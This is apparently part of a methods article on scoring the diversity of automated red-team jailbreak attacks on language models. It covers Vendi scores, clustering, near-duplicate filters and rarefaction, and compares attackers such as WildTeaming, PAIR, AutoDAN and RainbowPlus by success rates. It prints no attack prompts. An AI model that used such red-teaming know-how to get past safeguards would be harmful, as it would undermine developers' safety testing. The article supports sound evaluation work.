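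Only the lowest orders come close to counting the ten tactics, but in real data they would also count differences in wording. If the 991 attacks with the common tactic were all worded differently, each could add a small eigenvalue, and the order-0 score could approach a thousand. Pasarkar and Dieng ran into this problem with simulated molecules. When they removed one rare shape, which made up about 1% of the samples, the scores of order 0.5 and 1 changed clearly, but those of the lowest and highest orders hardly did. They attribute the failure of the low orders to variation within the common shapes. For image generators, they recommend an order between 0.1 and 0.5 to measure diversity and infinite order to detect duplicates.

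Low orders can detect duplicates too, if the duplicates are still few. Nielsen, Pasarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*, simulated a population of 100 varied virus genomes in which copies of a single genome gradually replaced the others. As the copies spread, the mean pairwise distance sometimes rose and sometimes fell, but a Vendi score of very low order fell steadily. Each copy replaces a distinct genome and so removes a small eigenvalue, which low orders weight heavily. The infinite-order score changes little until there are enough copies to affect the largest eigenvalue. An attacker settling on one template would presumably show the same pattern.

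### The choice of kernel

The function that produces the similarities is called the kernel. The similarity matrix it produces must not have negative eigenvalues, because the entropy formula takes their logarithms. Cosine similarity always meets this condition, but ratings from people or a language model may not.

The kernel determines what kind of diversity the score measures. When Friedman and Dieng compared the CIFAR-10 images pixel by pixel instead of by their embeddings, the score fell from 19.5 to 3.5. They also scored 500 Amazon review sentences for each star rating. The five-star sentences were the most diverse when similarity was measured by shared words and phrases, but the least diverse when it was measured with SimCSE, an embedding model built to capture meaning. Friedman and Dieng suggest that SimCSE gives high similarities to sentences with the same strong sentiment.

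The choice of kernel can also change how the diversity of two sets compares. *Entropy and Diversity* (Leinster, 2020) compares butterflies from the canopy of a rain forest with those from the understorey. The comparison changes when species of the same genus count as similar instead of wholly different, because this lowers the diversity of the understorey much less than that of the canopy.

**A high baseline similarity compresses the score.** Liu and Shu found that random Reddit comments had a mean similarity of 0.111 under one embedding model and 0.924 under another. If every pair in a set of a hundred comments had exactly the mean similarity, the set's Vendi score would be 82 under the first model and 1.8 under the second. Real similarities vary around their mean, so real scores would differ, but a Vendi score of 5 could mean great variety under the second model and very little under the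 first.

**A sharper kernel raises the score.** One way to counter the compression is to use a kernel in which similarity falls off faster with distance. A common choice is

k = e^(−t × distance)

where a larger t makes the kernel sharper. With cosine distance, this is the Gaussian kernel that Ospanov and Farnia use, because cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance between embeddings of length 1. The toy sets then have these Vendi scores:

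| t | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 2.34 |
| 2 | 3.10 | 4.97 |
| 10 | 5.29 | 6.00 |

At t = 10, Set A scores 5.29 out of 6, so the three rewordings of each question count as almost three separate prompts. At t = 0.5, even six questions about different aspects of cooking count as little more than two. Friedman and Dieng warn that every set looks diverse if the kernel is too sensitive, and none does if it is not sensitive enough.

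Sharper kernels have other drawbacks. With a Gaussian kernel, the score is no longer limited to d and may keep growing with the sample size. The eigenvalues also can't be computed from XᵀX, so large sets need an approximation. The Nyström method, for example, estimates the eigenvalues from a sample of m columns of K in O(nm²) steps.

### Is it the number of distinct prompts?

Nielsen and colleagues say that a set with a Vendi score of v is as diverse as one made up of v "completely dissimilar samples". A score of 12 therefore doesn't mean that the set contains twelve distinct prompts. The comparison also holds only under the chosen kernel. Friedman and Dieng tested sets of five captions, each set written by five people for the same photograph. Under a kernel based on shared words and phrases, these sets scored 4.88 on average, which Friedman and Dieng interpret as five almost completely dissimilar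 captions. A kernel built to capture meaning would probably give a much lower score, because the five captions describe one picture.

Exact duplicates can change the Vendi score by changing the balance of the set. Suppose an attacker writes 90 copies of one prompt and 10 copies of another that has nothing in common with it. The set contains two distinct prompts, but the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, so the score is 1.38. If a tester deletes the duplicates first, the score is 2.

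Whether to delete duplicates depends on the purpose. Nielsen and colleagues advise against removing them because they want to know what is circulating in a population. The same reasoning applies to a developer who wants to know what an attacker tends to write. But in a finished test suite, extra copies waste time but don't reduce coverage, so a score that falls when they are added is misleading.

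Duplicates can also distort error bars. The usual bootstrap draws items at random with replacement, and the repeated items would lower the Vendi score, so *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of website designs, avoids it.

For a set of 99 copies of one prompt and one completely unrelated prompt, the Vendi score is 1.06. With only nine copies, it would be 1.38, although the outlier is equally informative to the tester in both cases. A tester looking for a rare kind of attack should therefore not rely on the ordinary Vendi score to detect it.

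Suppose an attacker rewords a prompt little by little until nothing of the original remains, and the embeddings are evenly spaced along a quarter of a circle. Ten such prompts have a Vendi score of 1.69, and a thousand have about 1.61. A sharper kernel would give a higher score, because it would treat prompts a few degrees apart as different. There is no single correct count of distinct prompts, because no gap separates one kind from the next. The count depends on how much difference the tester thinks is enough.

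Different methods can also give different effective numbers for the same set. For 73 websites, *One Tool, One Taste?* reports an order-2 Vendi score of 12.0. It reports an order-2 effective number of 6.0 when the sites are instead sorted into six visual types, with each site that fits none of them counted as its own type. The Vendi score also depended on how much of each page was in the image, rising to 16.3 for the shallowest crop.

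### Metric-space magnitude

Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues object in *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations* (2024) that a Vendi score describes a set at one fixed resolution. The toy scores at different values of t illustrate this more general problem. With a coarse kernel, different tactics may count as the same, and with a fine one, rewordings of one prompt may count as different. A single score can't show how the result would change between the two.

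Their alternative, metric-space magnitude, is also an effective number of points. Computing it means inverting the matrix with entries e^(−t × distance) and adding up all the entries of the inverse. When every row of the original matrix has the same sum, as in the toy sets, the magnitude is n divided by that sum. For Set A at t = 2, each row adds up to 3.13, so the magnitude is 6/3.13 = 1.91.

Limbeck and colleagues repeat the calculation over a range of values of t. Increasing t is like zooming in on the set, which looks like a single point at low magnification and separates into individual texts at high enough magnification.

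| t | Magnitude of Set A | Magnitude of Set B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 2.34 |
| 10 | 3.46 | 5.91 |
| 50 | 5.92 | 6.00 |

The sets are almost indistinguishable at t = 0.5 and at t = 50. They differ most at intermediate values, where the prompts in Set B already count as distinct but the rewordings in Set A are still partly counted as one. Limbeck and colleagues take the area under the curve to get a single score.

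They also object that adding a text can lower a Vendi score. In their example, two points score 1.867. Adding an exact copy of one lowers the score to 1.77, and adding a near-copy instead lowers it to 1.809. The area under the magnitude curve is 4.602 for the two points, stays the same with the exact copy and rises to 4.613 with the near-copy. The exact-copy result follows from the definition, because a matrix with two identical rows has no inverse, so duplicates must be removed before the calculation. The near-copy result is more informative, since it shows that a trivial rewording raises the area only slightly and does not lower it.

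This behaviour suits a test suite, because adding a prompt can't reduce what the suite covers. It is less useful for detecting when an attacker repeats itself, which a developer can see from a fall in the Vendi score.

Limbeck and colleagues tested both measures on sets of ten machine-written sentences, produced at different randomness settings. The area under the magnitude curve predicted the setting best in 77% of repeated trials, and the Vendi score usually came second. This comparison isn't enough to tell whether magnitude is the better formula, because the area covers a range of resolutions and the Vendi score used only one kernel. A researcher could also compute the Vendi score at several values of t and report the curve.

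The area for one set depends on which other sets are in the comparison. When Limbeck and colleagues compare several sets, they find the value of t at which each set's magnitude reaches 95% of its number of texts, and stop the curves at the median of those values. Areas from different papers therefore can't be compared directly.

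## Counting clusters and near-duplicates

Unlike a Vendi score, clustering shows which attacks belong together. It sorts the texts into groups that a tester can read and name, and the number of groups can serve as a diversity score. This is the most direct way to measure variety, but every clustering method has at least one setting that the researcher must choose, and the count depends on it.

### K-means

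K-means takes the embeddings and a number of clusters, k. It places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each text to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its texts' embeddings. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. This makes the total squared distance between the embeddings and their centres small.

In k-means, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, so the count can't measure variety. With k = 4, k-means divides a thousand rewordings of one prompt into four clusters, and it does the same to a thousand unrelated prompts.

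Researchers often use the elbow method to choose k from the data. They run k-means with several values of k and look for the point after which extra clusters barely reduce the total squared distance. With embeddings of length 1, the lowest possible totals for the toy sets are:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 2.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Set B | 2.90 | 2.32 | 1.74 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 0 |

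Set A has a sharp elbow at two clusters, but Set B has none because its total falls by 0.58 with each added cluster. Every way of dividing Set B into k clusters gives the same total, so the clusters that k-means returns depend only on where the centres started.

Chern, Fan and Liu (2024), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, clustered human-written red-team prompts to see which kinds drew the most toxic replies. They used the elbow method to choose between one and ten clusters, settled on four, and read the prompts in each cluster to name it. Four clusters may suit that purpose, but the number is a poor measure of how varied the prompts were, because the search was capped at ten and someone had to judge when adding clusters brought only marginal improvement.

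Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) sorted simple harmful requests, mostly about cyberattacks, into 14 categories and set k to 14 before clustering. The clusters largely followed topic. For example, 4,569 of the 4,580 rows about keylogging (secretly recording what someone types) fell into one cluster. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the clusters validate their categories, but repetition in the data weakens this evidence. Each request appears about 912 times, once for every attack strategy they combined it with, and identical texts always land in the same cluster. Password cracking and privilege escalation have 912 rows each, so each of these categories probably contains a single request. Malware, which makes up 57% of the rows, appears in 13 of the 14 clusters.

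### Entropy of the cluster shares

K-means fixes the number of clusters but not their sizes, so the sizes can still measure balance. If pᵢ is the share of items in cluster i, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and the effective number of clusters is e^H. The Vendi score uses the same two formulas with eigenvalues in place of cluster shares.

Suppose k-means sorts 100 attacks from each attacker into four clusters. The first attacker has 25 attacks in each cluster, so the entropy H is ln 4 and the effective number of clusters is 4. The second has clusters of 70, 10, 10 and 10, so its entropy is 0.940 and its effective number is 2.56. The cluster sizes that Hossain and colleagues report give an effective number of about 10.5 for 14 clusters.

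*ASPIRE* (2026) reports two related measures for the categories of vulnerability its attacker found. The Gini-Simpson index, 1 − Σ pᵢ², is the probability that two randomly drawn items belong to different categories. It is 0.75 for the first attacker above and 0.48 for the second. Normalised entropy is H divided by ln K, where K is the number of categories. It is 1 for the first attacker and 0.68 for the second. If K is the number of clusters an attacker reached, the score is 1 whenever the clusters are equal in size, whether there are two or fifty. *ASPIRE* uses a fixed list of categories for K, so an attacker that reaches only a few scores lower.

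The effective number also depends on k. For Set A it is 2 with k = 2 but 2.75 with k = 3, because k-means has to split one of the two groups. A fair comparison of two attackers should cluster all their attacks together and then compute what share of each attacker's attacks falls in each cluster. The number of clusters each attacker reaches is then also somewhat informative, though it can't exceed k.

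### Merging above a similarity threshold

The second approach starts from the similarity matrix and a threshold. In its simplest form, it links every pair of texts whose similarity is at or above the threshold, then counts the separate groups of linked texts.

At a threshold of 0.5, Set A has two clusters and Set B has six. At 0.4, Set A still has two, but Set B has one, because every pair in it has a similarity of 0.42. So which set looks more varied depends on the threshold. Set A keeps its two clusters at any threshold above 0.1 and up to 0.9, which is better evidence of real groups than a count at one threshold.

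Small changes in similarity can also have a large effect on the cluster count. If the similarities in Set B rose from 0.49 to 0.51, its count at a threshold of 0.5 would drop from six to one, while its Vendi score would only fall from 3.92 to 3.79.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) built an inventory of tactics from about 16,900 hostile prompts that ordinary users had written to chatbots. GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of tactics in these prompts and supplied definitions. Merging similar definitions at a threshold of 0.75 left 5,688 clusters. The paper compared definitions because tactics with very different names could mean the same thing. Comparing definitions also keeps the topic of each attack mostly out of the calculation. But the number of clusters depends on the threshold, the number of prompts, and how GPT-4 worded the definitions.

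### Chaining

Linking can put very different texts in one cluster, an effect called chaining. If prompt a is similar to prompt b, and b is similar to c, all three end up in the same cluster even if a and c are not similar.

The attacker that rewords a prompt little by little is an extreme case. If ten prompts are spaced evenly along a quarter circle, neighbours are 10 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.985, while the first and last have a similarity of 0. Even a threshold of 0.98 puts all ten in one cluster.

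Other merging rules limit chaining. Complete linkage requires every pair in a cluster to meet the threshold, so at 0.75 the ten prompts form at least two clusters. Average linkage merges two clusters if the average similarity between their members meets the threshold. *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of the diversity of opinions in language-model simulations, uses average linkage with a threshold of 0.65. The same threshold can give different cluster counts under different rules.

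Researchers sometimes accept chaining. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether two texts are similar. Such a judge might match a with b and b with c, but not a with c. Counting linked groups gives a definite count despite this inconsistency, but it treats a and c as the same.

### Near-duplicate filters

A related method goes through the attacks in order, keeps each one only if it is different enough from all those already kept, and uses the number kept as the score. The order can change the score. With the chain a, b, c, starting from b keeps only b, while starting from a keeps both a and c.

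*WILDTEAMING at Scale* treats successful attacks as unique if their embedding similarity is below 0.75. An attacker gets 30 attempts at each harmful request, and the score averages the attacker's success rates at finding one, two, three, four and five unique attacks. An attacker that always finds exactly one unique attack scores 20%.

The table shows results against Vicuna-7B, an open model. WildTeaming combines the tactics in the inventory. PAIR has a language model revise its attacks repeatedly, and AutoDAN evolves new attacks from human-written ones.

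| Attacker | Ordinary success rate | Average for one to five unique attacks | Tactic clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 93.1% | 88.1% | 55 |
| PAIR | 94.3% | 59.5% | 27 |
| AutoDAN | 89.3% | 19.4% | 36 |

AutoDAN almost never found a second unique attack on the same request, yet its attacks contained more tactic clusters than PAIR's. The two counts use different units of text, and AutoDAN's near-copies presumably share a long template that combines many tactics.

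Filters can also compare wording. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) keep a successful attack only if its overlap with every earlier one, measured in pairs of adjacent words, is below one third. They chose this limit by inspecting examples. The filter catches light edits but not complete paraphrases, so they also count clusters of embeddings.

### Density-based clustering

Hu and colleagues count clusters with DBSCAN, which finds regions where texts are close together. It takes the embeddings and two settings, a distance ε and a minimum number of texts. A text is a core text if at least that many texts, usually including itself, lie within ε of it. Core texts within ε of one another share a cluster, and other texts within ε of a core text join that text's cluster. DBSCAN labels the unassigned texts "noise".

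With cosine distance, the toy sets give:

| ε | Minimum | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 clusters | 0 clusters, 6 unassigned |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 clusters | 1 cluster |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 clusters, 6 unassigned | 0 clusters, 6 unassigned |

Unassigned texts are a problem for a diversity measure because they may be the most distinctive attacks in the set. At ε = 0.5, Set B's six prompts are too different to form any clusters, so the set scores zero if unassigned prompts are ignored and six if each counts as its own cluster. *Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) instead assigns leftover documents to clusters according to their nearest neighbours, which keeps the cluster count the same but hides how unusual those documents were. DBSCAN is also prone to chaining, in which a row of core texts connects two distant texts and puts them in the same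 cluster.

Hu and colleagues ran DBSCAN on up to 1,000 successful attacks for each category of harm, with ε = 0.3. One trained attacker averaged 182 clusters per category. A second, trained on data with the most similar attacks removed, averaged 346. Changing ε changed the counts, but the second attacker had more clusters at every value they compared. They note that DBSCAN tends to put all the texts in a single cluster when ε is large and to leave each text on its own when ε is small.

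The counts would still be hard to reproduce because Hu and colleagues specify neither the distance measure nor the minimum number of texts. An ε of 0.3 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.7 if they used cosine distance, but 0.955 if they used straight-line distance between embeddings of length 1.

HDBSCAN removes the need to choose one ε by examining many density levels and keeping the clusters that persist across them. The researcher still chooses a minimum cluster size. *Scene Graph-Guided Generative AI Framework for Synthesizing and Evaluating Industrial Hazard Scenarios* (2025) used a minimum of 30. With the same setting, a tactic that appeared in 29 attacks could not form its own cluster.

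HDBSCAN does not always find usable groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applied it to model responses to 50 prompts and treated a result as degenerate if it had fewer than three or more than ten clusters, or left over half the responses unassigned. The paper used a different algorithm for 34 of the 50 prompts. This rule suits studies that need several groups to compare, but not diversity measurement, because one cluster may be correct when a model keeps giving the same answer.

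### How much the settings change the count

*When Models Disagree* (2026) clusters the labels that language models gave to public comments. It found 66 clusters at a distance threshold of 0.3, 52 at 0.4 and 36 at 0.5, so a fairly small change in the threshold almost halved the count.

*One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) found more stable results comparing seven methods of searching for model failures. Raising the similarity threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 increased the counts by 3% to 12% and left the order of the methods unchanged. But the range of thresholds was narrow, and only failures with the same starting input and the same wrong output could merge. The paper also measured similarity between the model's internal activations, not text embeddings. The toy sets show that the order can reverse over a wider range.

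Changing the algorithm can matter more. In *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026), HDBSCAN found an average of 33 clusters in photographs of 30 bird species, while DBSCAN found 256 from the same kind of embeddings.

Standard cluster-quality scores don't settle which setting is right. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) tried merging thresholds from 0.75 to 0.90. The scores improved as the threshold rose, but 0.90 produced so many small, redundant clusters that the study used 0.85. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graph* (2025), HDBSCAN got its best quality score with a minimum cluster size of five, which gave 1,724 clusters and left 36.9% of the items unassigned. The study chose a minimum of 25 instead because this brought the count close to the 69 known classes.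 Matching a known count is reasonable for sorting data, but the resulting number of clusters doesn't measure variety.

Cluster counts are more informative when reported over a range of settings. *Clustering without clusters* (2026), a study of brain recordings, ran HDBSCAN with minimum cluster sizes from 0.25% to 12% of the data and recorded the number of clusters and the share of unassigned points. Plotting both against the minimum size helps distinguish several real groups from one continuous spread whose dense core shrinks as the minimum rises.

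### What to report with a cluster count

To make a cluster count reproducible, researchers need to state:

- what they clustered (whole attacks, plain requests or tactic descriptions), how many texts there were, and which ones they removed beforehand;
- the embedding model and version, any scaling, and any reduction in dimensions, which in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) generally increased both the clusters and the unassigned items that HDBSCAN produced;
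- the algorithm and merging rule, and whether the threshold applies to cosine similarity, cosine distance or straight-line distance;
- every other setting, including software defaults, the random seed for k-means, and the order of the texts for a near-duplicate filter;
- how many texts remained unassigned and how they entered the count;
- how they chose the settings, what the count was at nearby values, and how many texts each cluster contained.

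## Sample size and rarefaction

Most diversity scores change as an attacker writes more attacks, even if the attacker stays the same. A thousand attacks usually contain more clusters than fifty from the same attacker, so a comparison of sets of different sizes may mostly reflect that difference. Ecologists face the same problem when they compare the number of species in a large catch and a small one, and most of the remedies come from ecology.

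### How each measure changes with size

If an attacker draws every attack independently from one fixed mix of tactics, every pair of attacks has the same expected distance. The mean pairwise distance therefore has the same expected value at every sample size, although it is noisier in small samples. This holds only if the mean leaves out each text's zero distance from itself. Including those zeros multiplies the mean by (n − 1)/n, which would lower Set A's score from 0.58 to 0.48. A sum of pairwise distances grows roughly with the square of the sample size.

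Vendi scores usually rise with sample size. The table shows sets in which every pair of attacks has a similarity of 0.5:

| Number of attacks | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Vendi score, order 1 | 5.3 | 19.4 | 63.0 |
| Vendi score, order 2 | 3.08 | 3.88 | 3.99 |

The order-2 score levels off because it depends on the mean squared similarity, and the diagonal of ones makes up only 1/n of the matrix. If s is the mean squared similarity between different attacks, then

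VS₂ = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

As n grows, this approaches 1/s, which is 4 in the table. The sample has to be many times larger than that limit before the score gets close to it. An attacker whose limit is 100 would score only about 50 on a sample of 100 attacks.

Cluster counts generally rise too, because a new attack can start a new cluster. But if the method links all pairs whose similarity is above a threshold, a new attack can also merge two existing clusters and lower the count.

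The ratio of unique items to total items tends to fall as the sample grows. Perez and colleagues reported one such ratio, the percentage of three-word sequences in their attacks that were unique. If an attacker picked at random from 100 equally likely phrases, 50 draws would contain about 39 different phrases, or 79% of the total. A thousand draws would contain all 100 phrases, or 10% of the total.

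Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, also depends on sample size. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* describes it as comparing each text with all earlier texts, so a match becomes more likely as the set grows. A larger set can therefore look less varied by Self-BLEU but more varied by a cluster count.

### The RainbowPlus comparison

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) compares an attack generator of the same name with an earlier one, Rainbow Teaming. Both store prompts in a grid whose cells combine a risk category with an attack style. Rainbow Teaming keeps one prompt per cell, while RainbowPlus keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold. After 1,000 iterations against Ministral-8B, an open model, Rainbow Teaming had 100 prompts and RainbowPlus averaged 10,418. The paper presents this as about 100 times more unique prompts.

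Much of that difference follows from the storage rule, because Rainbow Teaming would have kept one prompt per cell however many successful prompts it found. "Unique" is also a weak claim, because the printed algorithm compares a new prompt's wording only with that of its parent, the prompt that the generator rewrote, and not with the rest of the archive. Two prompts with different parents could therefore be near-copies.

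Dang and colleagues measure diversity as one minus Self-BLEU, and RainbowPlus and Rainbow Teaming both score 0.84. Across four target models, RainbowPlus scored between 0.06 lower and 0.02 higher than Rainbow Teaming. Because Self-BLEU is slow to compute on large sets, Dang and colleagues calculated it for a version of RainbowPlus that keeps only the best prompt in each cell, so the sets compared are similar in size. The paper gives no diversity score for the full archive of 10,418 prompts.

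Dang and colleagues also plot prompt embeddings in two dimensions and note that RainbowPlus covers a wider range. Adding points can widen a range but not narrow it, so if the plot includes the full archive, RainbowPlus would probably cover a wider range even if its prompts were no more varied.

Taking one prompt per cell from both archives is a fairer comparison than drawing 100 random prompts from the larger one. If the larger archive's 10,418 prompts were spread evenly over 100 cells, a random 100 would cover only about 63 cells, while Rainbow Teaming's 100 prompts cover all 100 by design.

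### Rarefaction

Rarefaction compares sets of unequal size by calculating what the larger set would show in random subsets as small as the other set. The formula comes from Hurlbert (1971), in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity*. If a set has N items, with Nᵢ of them in cluster i, the expected number of clusters in a random subset of n items is

E(Sₙ) = Σ [1 − C(N − Nᵢ, n) / C(N, n)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that the subset contains no items from cluster i, so each term of the sum is the probability that cluster i appears in the subset.

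Suppose Set X has 1,000 successful attacks in 20 clusters. One cluster contains 905 attacks, and the other 19 contain 5 each. Set Y has 50 successful attacks in 15 clusters. X has more clusters, but it also has 20 times as many attacks.

A random 50 attacks from X miss a cluster of five if all five members are among the 950 left out:

(950 × 949 × 948 × 947 × 946) / (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) = 0.773

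Each small cluster therefore has a 0.227 chance of appearing, so on average 4.3 of the nineteen appear. The large cluster is practically certain to appear, which brings the expected total to 5.3, compared with 15 for Y. The standard deviation of the count across subsets is just under 2, so a subset of X with 15 clusters would be very unusual.

In the next table, which adds other measures, attacks in the same cluster count as identical and attacks in different clusters count as having nothing in common. Ten of the clusters in Y have 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 attacks, and the other five have one each.

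| | Y, all 50 | X, 50 drawn | X, 200 drawn | X, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 15 | 5.3 | 13.8 | 20 |
| Clusters per attack | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Mean distance | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Vendi score | 11.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

X ranks ahead only on the raw cluster count. This measure gives each rare cluster as much weight as the cluster with 905 members, and a larger sample mostly adds rare clusters.

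The mean distance in this table is the probability that two different attacks, drawn at random, belong to different clusters. Two attacks cover one cluster if they belong to the same one and two if they don't, so the expected count at n = 2 is one plus the mean distance, or 1.18 for X. The mean distance therefore determines the start of the rarefaction curve, which ends at the raw count.

Hurlbert recommends plotting the whole curve because two curves can cross, which a result at one value of n would hide. Suppose one attacker uses five tactics equally often, and another uses one tactic 80% of the time and twenty others 1% of the time each. After five draws, the first shows 3.4 tactics on average and the second 2.0. The curves cross at about 22 draws, and after 100 the second attacker averages 13.7 tactics and the first 5.0.

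If a single value of n is needed, it should have a practical meaning. Hurlbert interprets n as the number of individuals an animal meets in a given time. For a developer, n could be the number of failures the safety team has time to investigate.

No published work appears to use rarefaction on a red-team set. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as a search for new species. The closest example from language models is *Formal Disco* (2026), which generates programs with proofs of correctness and uses rarefaction curves to compare them with existing datasets of different sizes. In one comparison at equal size, its programs were more varied on three of four features.

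### Comparison at equal coverage

Sets of equal size can capture different shares of the tactics they are drawn from. In ten draws, an attacker with 10 equally common tactics shows 6.5 of them on average, and one with 100 shows 9.6. The second attacker appears only 47% more varied despite having ten times as many tactics.

Chao and Jost proposed in 2012 that ecologists compare samples at equal coverage instead. Sample coverage is the share of the population that belongs to kinds already in the sample. For attacks, it is the probability that the attacker's next attack will use a tactic the tester has already seen. Ten draws from the first attacker cover 65% of its output. The second attacker needs about 105 draws to reach the same coverage, and by then it has shown 65 tactics, ten times as many as the first.

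A tester doesn't know the true coverage but can estimate it with a method from Good and Turing:

coverage ≈ 1 − f₁/n

where f₁ is the number of singletons, kinds that appear exactly once. To see why, remove one attack from the sample and ask whether the others already include its kind. They don't if the attack is a singleton. The share of singletons is therefore the share of attacks that would have been new to the rest of the sample. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, note that this estimate is exactly right on average for a sample with one fewer item. Its bias for the full sample is at most 2/(n + 1), and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

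Y has five singletons among 50 attacks, so its estimated coverage is 90%. X has none, so its estimated coverage is 100%. To compare them at 90%, the tester must cut X to two or three attacks, which show about 1.2 clusters on average. One cluster accounts for over 90% of X, so its other nineteen clusters hardly affect the comparison. Comparing at 90% is reasonable for describing what an attacker usually does but not for finding rare weaknesses, which requires coverage close to 100%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a tactic that makes up 1% of an attacker's output, a tester needs 299 draws.

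### Estimating the unseen kinds

Coverage does not say how many kinds are missing, because 10% of an attacker's output could be one tactic or a thousand. Chao's estimator, usually called Chao1, gives a lower bound from the number of singletons and the number of kinds that appear twice, f₂:

total kinds ≥ observed kinds + f₁² / (2f₂)

For Y, this gives 15 + 25/6, or about 19 clusters. The bound comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that in large samples the expected number of unseen kinds is at least f₁²/(2f₂), with equality only if all kinds are equally common. Some kinds are usually much rarer than others, so the true number may be far higher.

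*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model's 15 answers to one question form six clusters, including three singletons and two clusters of two. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share is 3/15 = 0.20, close to the 0.21 that the example assumes. Chao1 estimates only 2.25 unseen meanings, whereas the example assumes 21, each with a probability of 1%.

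Both estimates are also unstable in small samples. If one of the three singletons had appeared twice and the largest cluster had one answer fewer, the estimated unseen share would fall from 0.20 to 0.13 and Chao1 would add only 0.67. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose shifting the Good–Turing estimate towards 0.5 when singletons dominate the sample.

A tester may also want to know how many new kinds further testing would find. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) describes the classic case of a naturalist who trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on, and asked how many new species he would find in another two years. Good and Toulmin's formula alternately adds and subtracts these counts, 118 − 74 + 44 − …, which gives an estimate of 75 new species.

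For a new sample t times as large as the old one, the formula multiplies the count of kinds seen i times by tⁱ. It works well up to t = 1 but can fail badly beyond that. For Y, it predicts about two new clusters in the next 25 successes (t = 0.5) and −1,314 in the next 100 (t = 2). Smoothed versions can work for larger t, but Orlitsky and colleagues prove that no method can predict reliably once t exceeds a limit that grows with the logarithm of the old sample's size.

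### Vendi scores from small samples

Rarefaction also works for the Vendi score. The researcher draws many random subsets of the same size from each set without replacement and averages their scores. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) uses the same approach for the entropy of words in posts by AI agents, because the raw entropy depends on how much text each sample contains.

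Rarefying makes the Vendi scores of two sets comparable, but each score is still lower than it would be for an unlimited sample. Ospanov and Farnia conclude that for a kernel with a finite number of dimensions, such as cosine similarity, a sample on the order of that number is enough to get close to the unlimited-sample score. In their test with 768-dimensional image embeddings, the cosine score had almost settled at 5,000 images.

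The theorem behind this conclusion supports it much less strongly than the experiment does. With 768 dimensions, 5,000 samples and 95% confidence, the score could be wrong by a factor of several billion and still fall within the theorem's error bound. The rule is therefore better treated as an experimental finding than as a guarantee.

A Gaussian kernel has infinitely many dimensions, and its score was still rising at 20,000 samples in their tests on images, videos and text. The text consisted of paragraphs GPT-4 wrote about 100 countries. They prove that the score converges under every kernel for order 2 and above, but the error bound for this result is also loose. If the true order-2 score were 25, the 95% bound would allow a sample of 20,000 to score anywhere from 13 to 66.

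The proposed remedy for order 1 is the truncated Vendi score, which keeps the t largest eigenvalues and divides the sum of the rest equally among them. A sample size on the order of t is then enough to estimate this score under any kernel. With t = 10,000, the truncated Gaussian scores settled shortly after 10,000 samples.

Truncation replaces the Vendi score with a different quantity, whose maximum is t. With t = 2, Set A's eigenvalues become 0.55 and 0.45, and its score is 1.99. Set B's become 0.71 and 0.29, and its score is 1.83. The full Vendi scores were 2.66 for Set A and 4.35 for Set B, so truncation reverses their order. A small red-team set requires a small t, which makes this kind of distortion more likely.

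Many red-team sets are far too small to reach the limit. With Tava's eight attacks per behaviour, for example, a Vendi score for one behaviour could not exceed eight. Scores from such sets are useful only for comparing sets of the same size.

### Attacks that are not independent draws

Hurlbert's formula exactly describes random subsets of a given set. Using it to describe the attacker also requires assuming that the set is a random sample of what the attacker writes. Hurlbert warns that results from sets collected in other ways are less conclusive.

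A search that builds on earlier attacks violates this assumption. RainbowPlus writes new prompts by rewriting stored ones, so one successful prompt can lead to many similar ones. An attacker also changes during training. Each of Tava's three runs produced 36,864 training attacks over 24 updates, while the variety of the attacker's output fell by more than a third. A random subset of all those attacks would mix output from early and late versions of the attacker, so it would not accurately represent either.

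Ecologists call a similar problem patchiness. Colwell and colleagues (2004) note that rarefying by individuals assumes random mixing, and describe a method that uses whole samples as units instead. In red-teaming, a complete search run would be a natural unit.

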